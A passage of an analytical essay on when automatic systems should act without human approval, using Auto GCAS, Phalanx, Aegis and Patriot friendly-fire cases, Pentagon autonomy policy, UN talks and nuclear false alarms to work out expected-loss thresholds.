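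A harmful false activation calls for a faster response, especially if the pilot could not stop it or if it followed a fleet-wide software update. Auto GCAS prevents about 1.3 crashes a year at the old rate, so switching it off across the fleet for a month would lose about 0.11 aircraft on average. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if the fault has more than about an 11 percent chance of destroying an aircraft in that month.

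If expected losses were the only criterion, the system would be permanently withdrawn once it destroyed about 1.3 aircraft a year, the rate at which it does as much harm as good. A programme that ranks doing no harm above preventing collisions needs a much lower limit. It should set that limit before the system's first save, because afterwards the people deciding will know the pilots it saved.

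## Automatic weapons, where a false activation kills others

When an automatic gun or missile fires by mistake, the people it kills are usually in someone else's aircraft and could not have switched the weapon off. Navies and armies use such weapons anyway because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide whether to fire.

### How many seconds a crew has

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship carried a Phalanx gun built to shoot down such missiles, but it was in standby and never fired.

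An Exocet flies at about 315 metres a second, a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. In normal air, a radar can see it at a distance of about:

distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 3 metres from at most 25.6 kilometres away. The table gives the time from that point to impact, and the time the missile spends within Phalanx's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres.

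| Missile speed | From first possible detection | Within reach of Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| 315 metres a second (Exocet) | 81 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 680 metres a second (twice the speed of sound) | 38 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

These are best cases, since radar echoes from the waves can hide a low missile for longer. A person could plausibly judge a single Exocet in 81 seconds. But if each judgement takes 20 seconds, one officer can deal with about four missiles before the rest arrive, which is why attackers fire them in salvos. At Phalanx range there isn't time to judge even one missile. The five seconds that collision avoidance logic allows a pilot to respond would use up all the time available, so a veto would be worthless. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had got within about a mile of the ship.

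Bases on land usually have longer to respond. Course slides on the Patriot missile system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. Crews have less time, because the radar must first detect the missile and calculate where it will land.

### What the operator can stop

Three American systems show the range of arrangements. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires about 75 rounds a second as a ship's last defence. Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer, and Patriot is the Army's truck-mounted missile system. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic, in an account published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). The description of Aegis modes below follows *Army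 of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

| System and mode | What the machine does alone | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Searches, tracks and recommends a target | Any shot, because the gun waits for a command |
| Phalanx, automatic | Also opens fire | The firing, if there is time to press a button |
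| Aegis, semi-automatic | Carries out an attack on a target that a person has chosen | Any attack, by not choosing the target |
| Aegis, "auto-special" | Fires at anything that matches rules the crew has entered | One attack, or all firing by turning a key |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies and ranks targets | Any launch, by withholding approval |
| Patriot, automatic | Launches at targets that meet its criteria | A launch that has not yet happened, and sometimes a missile in flight |

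American air defence crews use two orders to stop firing. After "cease fire" they launch nothing more, but missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also means destroying those missiles if the weapon allows it. Neither order can stop bullets that have already been fired. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds.

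An automatic weapon can fire at something other than the intended target even when a person has approved the shot. During an exercise in 1996, the crew of a Japanese destroyer ordered its Phalanx gun to fire at a target that an American A-6 was towing. They gave the order too soon, and the gun locked on to the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected and survived.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

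In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The computer's criteria were very broad because its designers had based them on all the anti-radiation missiles in the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as it began its descent. The battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio signal, and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement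 allowed.

Several other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about other aircraft nearby. The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not considered where the Patriots were pointing.

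The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes, which may include the missile's flight and the crew's checks. The inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and included little on recognising false alarms.

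The operators' decision not to wait was reasonable because they believed they faced a missile, and waiting would have risked their lives if they were right. Waiting would have made a harmless aircraft easier to recognise, just as it helps Auto GCAS avoid false activations, but their training had not prepared them to use the time that way.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq. The pilot saw the missile and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, but was killed. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, Patriot crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby to prevent automatic fire. When the false track appeared, a commander ordered a crew to ready its launchers as a precaution, and the system, still in automatic mode, fired. If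 that is right, nobody decided to shoot, and the order to ready the launchers removed the only barrier between a false classification and a launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found the operating protocol "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks that never came. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so a person apparently took the final step. The two cases therefore had the same outcome despite involving different amounts of automation.

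The board was blunter about identification. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Trench Art, commanders then barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to rely on the unencrypted IFF.

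### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas protected by Patriot. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot intercepted eight of them and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile. Around 60 Patriot units were monitoring the airspace, so if each unit detected each flight once, there were nearly 2.5 million chances to make a mistake.

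The two shootdowns amount to one error per 20,500 sorties, but they were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18 percent fratricide rate unacceptable. By Bayes' rule, even a low error rate per sortie can produce a high share of mistaken engagements when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. The table assumes that the system engages all nine real missiles.

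| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual rate) | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 451,000 | 0.09 | 99% |

To make 99 percent of its engagements correct, Patriot would have needed an error rate about 22 times lower. By the rule of three, proving such a rate would take about 1.35 million friendly sorties without a mistake, or 33 air campaigns of that size. Because there were only two events, the long-run share of engagements against friendly aircraft could plausibly range from about 3 to 45 percent.

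Firing still appears to have been right on average. The MIT slides suggest that a missed missile could kill thousands, while a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten people. Those numbers assume a chemical or biological warhead, which commanders feared but Iraq did not use. A conventional warhead kills fewer people. The deadliest Iraqi strike on American troops in 1991 killed 28, after a Patriot battery failed to track the missile. If firing prevents 90 percent of those deaths and a mistake kills two aircrew, the activation threshold is 2 / (2 + 0.9 × 28), or about 7 percent. Patriot's alarms were correct 82 percent of the time, far above that threshold.

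But that average mixes two kinds of alarm. Every real threat in the board's count was a ballistic missile, and the board mentions no Iraqi attack with an anti-radiation missile. If there were none, every alarm of the kind that killed the Tornado's crew was bound to be false, however accurate the classifier. An anti-radiation missile would also kill fewer people than a strike on a barracks. If it would kill five on average, the threshold rises to about 31 percent, which no alarm of that kind could have reached without real attacks. The inquiry made the same point when it said the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Someone should have set a base rate for each type of threat in this war before switching the system on.

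MIT Technology Review interprets the board's findings as a criticism of deploying too many batteries because of flawed intelligence. That criticism makes sense arithmetically, since each extra battery adds chances for error and there were only nine missiles to stop. Half as many batteries would have observed friendly aircraft roughly half as often.

### Whether a human decision is safer

The board's remedy was to give operators more control, but the record of weapons that people fired deliberately gives little reason to think this alone is enough.

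On 3 July 1988, less than 14 months after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf. During the fighting, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

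The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft may have been on the ground. The investigators attributed the errors to stress and to an expectation of attack that led the crew to misread their displays. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning that the aircraft was a possible threat, which was several times as long as the Patriot crew had.

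The threshold for that decision is very different from Patriot's. If a successful attack would have killed 37 sailors, as on the Stark, and firing would have prevented 90 percent of those deaths, the captain needed to be about 90 percent sure that the contact was not an airliner. Even if the attack would have killed 400, he needed to be about 45 percent sure. The reports he received probably made him confident enough to fire, but they were wrong, and the correct altitude was in the computer.

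An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the flight, because a rule based on heading, range and a missing reply to radio warnings might well have matched it. It would have been better to use the machine to check the human. A display showing that the track was climbing could have exposed the mistake before the launch, much as a run-time monitor checks a pilot's command before passing it on.

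Iranian air defence made a comparable error on 8 January 2020, when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew of a mobile launcher had moved it without realigning it, which left its bearings off by 107 degrees. The operator fired without waiting for permission because he could not reach his command centre. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, considered that account incomplete.

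In the U.S. Navy's most recent case, on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier the ship was escorting in the Red Sea. Both airmen ejected and survived, unlike the Tornado's crew. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which narrowly escaped. The Gettysburg's crew had been defending against Houthi drones and missiles and mistook the jets for incoming cruise missiles. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, faulted the captain's decision, but it also described failures in the identification equipment and the data links between ships, and too little group training. These findings closely resemble those of the Tornado inquiry 21 years earlier.

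In March 2026, during the war with Iran, U.S. Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all ejected safely. Central Command didn't identify the weapon in the announcement or suggest that anything had fired automatically, so the case isn't yet evidence for or against automation.

These cases can't settle which is safer, because nobody knows how many times crews correctly held their fire. They do suggest that human approval helps more when the operator has information the computer lacks. An operator who sees only what the computer sees, and has learned to trust it, will tend to repeat its mistakes, like a second angle-of-attack vane frozen at the same angle as the first. Suppose an operator with an independent source of information would stop 90 percent of false engagements, while one looking at the same radar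 picture would stop 10 percent. The expected number of shootdowns in 2003 would fall from two to 0.2 with the first operator and to 1.8 with the second. Loading the right IFF codes and connecting the battery to its headquarters would probably have protected the Tornado better than adding another approval step.

### What the Pentagon requires

U.S. policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this definition has barely changed since 2012. By that definition, Phalanx in automatic mode has been an autonomous weapon for more than four decades.

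The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Operators must have clear ways to switch functions on and off, and developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

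That last requirement has no equivalent in aviation, because terrain doesn't change to deceive a warning system. An enemy can use decoys to trigger a weapon or make a missile look harmless. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure. An error rate measured in peacetime tests may therefore be too low once someone has a reason to cause errors.

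Three senior officials must also approve new autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the weapons enter service. A substantial change to the software, the mission or the expected targets requires new approval. This rule did not exist in 2003, but it would have suited the Patriots used that year, because the Army took them to a different kind of war from the one they were designed for.

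Defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them, they engage only "materiel targets", and they defend an occupied base or vehicle against attacks that are time-critical or meant to saturate the defence. These are the situations in which short reaction times make the strongest case for automation. Testing requirements and the law of war still apply, and officials have to document that the weapon qualifies for the exemption.

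In 2012 the Department of Defense's exception for local defence ruled out "selecting humans as targets", wording that the phrase about materiel targets has since replaced. Neither version would have protected the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as a missile, and a restriction on targets depends on the weapon identifying them correctly.

The 2023 version also extends the exception to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where the case for it is weaker. Suppose a supervised weapon protects a $30 million drone, and a mistake would destroy a $45 million fighter and kill the two people aboard, each life valued at $14.2 million, the figure American regulators use. If firing would save the drone nine times in ten, the threshold for firing is about 73 percent. It would be about 17 percent if the weapon protected 28 people instead, yet the same exemption from review covers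 both cases.

The rules may already have changed again. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable for how AI is used. These aims don't determine how much supervision a weapon will need.

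NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes how the US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, without publishing it. In the new text, the military anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now, and says that the speed of war may eventually require complete autonomy. It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true even though Phalanx fires by itself, because Phalanx follows rules that engineers wrote and is not usually called AI.

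### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom among the countries that, as of 2023, had consistently resisted negotiating a binding agreement. The clinic also argues that the American directive could make development easier instead of controlling it.

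Outside the Geneva talks, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations on lethal autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. The Geneva group has until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the treaty's members are due to review the result that November.

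An agreement could still allow automatic ship defence. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It proposed limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons, the time and area in which they operate, and the situations in which they are used, and requiring that a person be able to intervene. A gun that fires only at fast objects heading for its own ship could probably meet those conditions in open water, but less easily near a busy airport.

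### Necessity, and who answers for mistakes

The military case for automatic firing is strongest for a weapon like Phalanx. If the crew can't respond in time, requiring their consent amounts to switching the weapon off, and the attack on the Stark shows that sailors can die as a result. A defended warship can also protect others by escorting merchant ships that have no defences. An attacker who knew that every shot needed approval would send too many missiles for the operators to approve each shot in time.

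This argument applies only when an attack is already under way and the target will arrive within seconds, a limit its supporters sometimes overlook. A weapons depot or a parked launcher will often still be there in ten minutes. The April doctrine cites the speed of warfare in discussing targeting in general, but speed is a reason to remove the person only if waiting would cause a loss. The crew of the Vincennes had minutes and would have done better to use them to check the aircraft's altitude.

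Critics object that supervision can be nominal. In Iraq in 2003, some 60 Patriot units engaged nine missiles between them, a rate of one engagement per unit every 200 days. Bainbridge doubted that people can watch a quiet display attentively for much more than half an hour. An operator who has seen no real missile for months, and then has a minute to overrule a system he was trained to trust, has little authority in practice. His presence can even do harm if it persuades an official that a weapon qualifies for the exception from review.

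Better training could help, particularly drills that include false alarms in realistic proportions. But such drills would consist almost entirely of false alarms, and a crew used to dismissing them might dismiss a real missile. For the shortest engagements, I think the objection succeeds, and the human judgement has to come earlier, from whoever decides when, where and against which targets to enable the automatic mode.

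After the Tornado was shot down, the inquiry listed eight groups of contributing factors and found that the battery crew had complied with their rules of engagement. The people who set the criteria, planned the routes, shipped the radios and wrote the rules shared the blame, and none of them had meant to kill anyone. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that this will become normal and that each person's share of the blame will be too small to punish. The official American answer is that the commander remains responsible. That is fair only if commanders know the system's error rate in the conditions they face, and in 2003 they could not have known it.

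A government can also take responsibility without convicting anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, or about $250,000 per victim, without accepting legal liability. Even allowing for inflation, that is a small fraction of the $14.2 million that American regulators would now spend to prevent one death. A navy that weighed false activations by what it pays for them would fire far too readily. This is another reason to cap the risk to outsiders instead of trading it against the crew's safety.

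### Nuclear retaliation

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Interceptors and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. The displayed attack was a training scenario that someone had fed into the live system.

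On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he did not fully trust the system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

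In both cases people had information beyond the alarm, either from other sensors or from an understanding of what an attack would look like. Neither officer could launch a weapon, so the alarms might have gone no further even if the officers had misjudged them. But a machine that retaliated on warning data alone could have started a nuclear war twice in four years.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment jointly in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement. These are political promises with no means of verification. The American position has become less explicit. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had forbidden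 using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex. Congress separately passed a statement of policy in December 2024 that supports requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

In the formula, the benefit of acting is the share of the loss that it prevents. Unlike Phalanx, which can stop a missile, automatic retaliation can't stop warheads already in flight. If it prevents none of the loss, then under the formula it is never justified, even when the attack is certain. But retaliation could destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired. Suppose that this prevented a tenth of the loss, and that a mistaken launch would be as bad as a real attack because the other side would answer it. The threshold would then be about 91 percent.

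That calculation leaves out the main argument for automatic retaliation, which is that it could deter an attack. An enemy that believes a surprise attack could kill the leadership and prevent a response has a reason to strike first. A guarantee of retaliation removes that reason. It could also let leaders wait when a warning is doubtful, since they wouldn't fear losing the chance to respond. By most accounts the Soviet system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", was built partly for this purpose. It would pass launch authority to a surviving crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had been lost. In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated system for the United States because new weapons were shortening the time a president would have to respond.

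Automatic retaliation may deter attacks, but if a deliberate attack and an accidental war are equally bad, it is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of a false launch. Two false launches in the four decades of the Cold War would have meant a 5 percent chance each year. If the chance of a deliberate attack was 1 percent a year, even perfect deterrence could not have made up for that. A trigger that waited for actual explosions would launch falsely much less often, because sunlight on clouds doesn't set off seismometers. But if it lowered the yearly chance of attack by a tenth of a percentage point, its designers would have to show that it would launch falsely less than once in 1,000 years. By the rule of three, that would take 3,000 years of operation without a false launch.

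A state can get most of the same deterrent from missile submarines, which an enemy can't reliably find. Their crews could wait hours or days to learn what had happened, so retaliation doesn't require the response within seconds that justifies an automatic gun on a ship.
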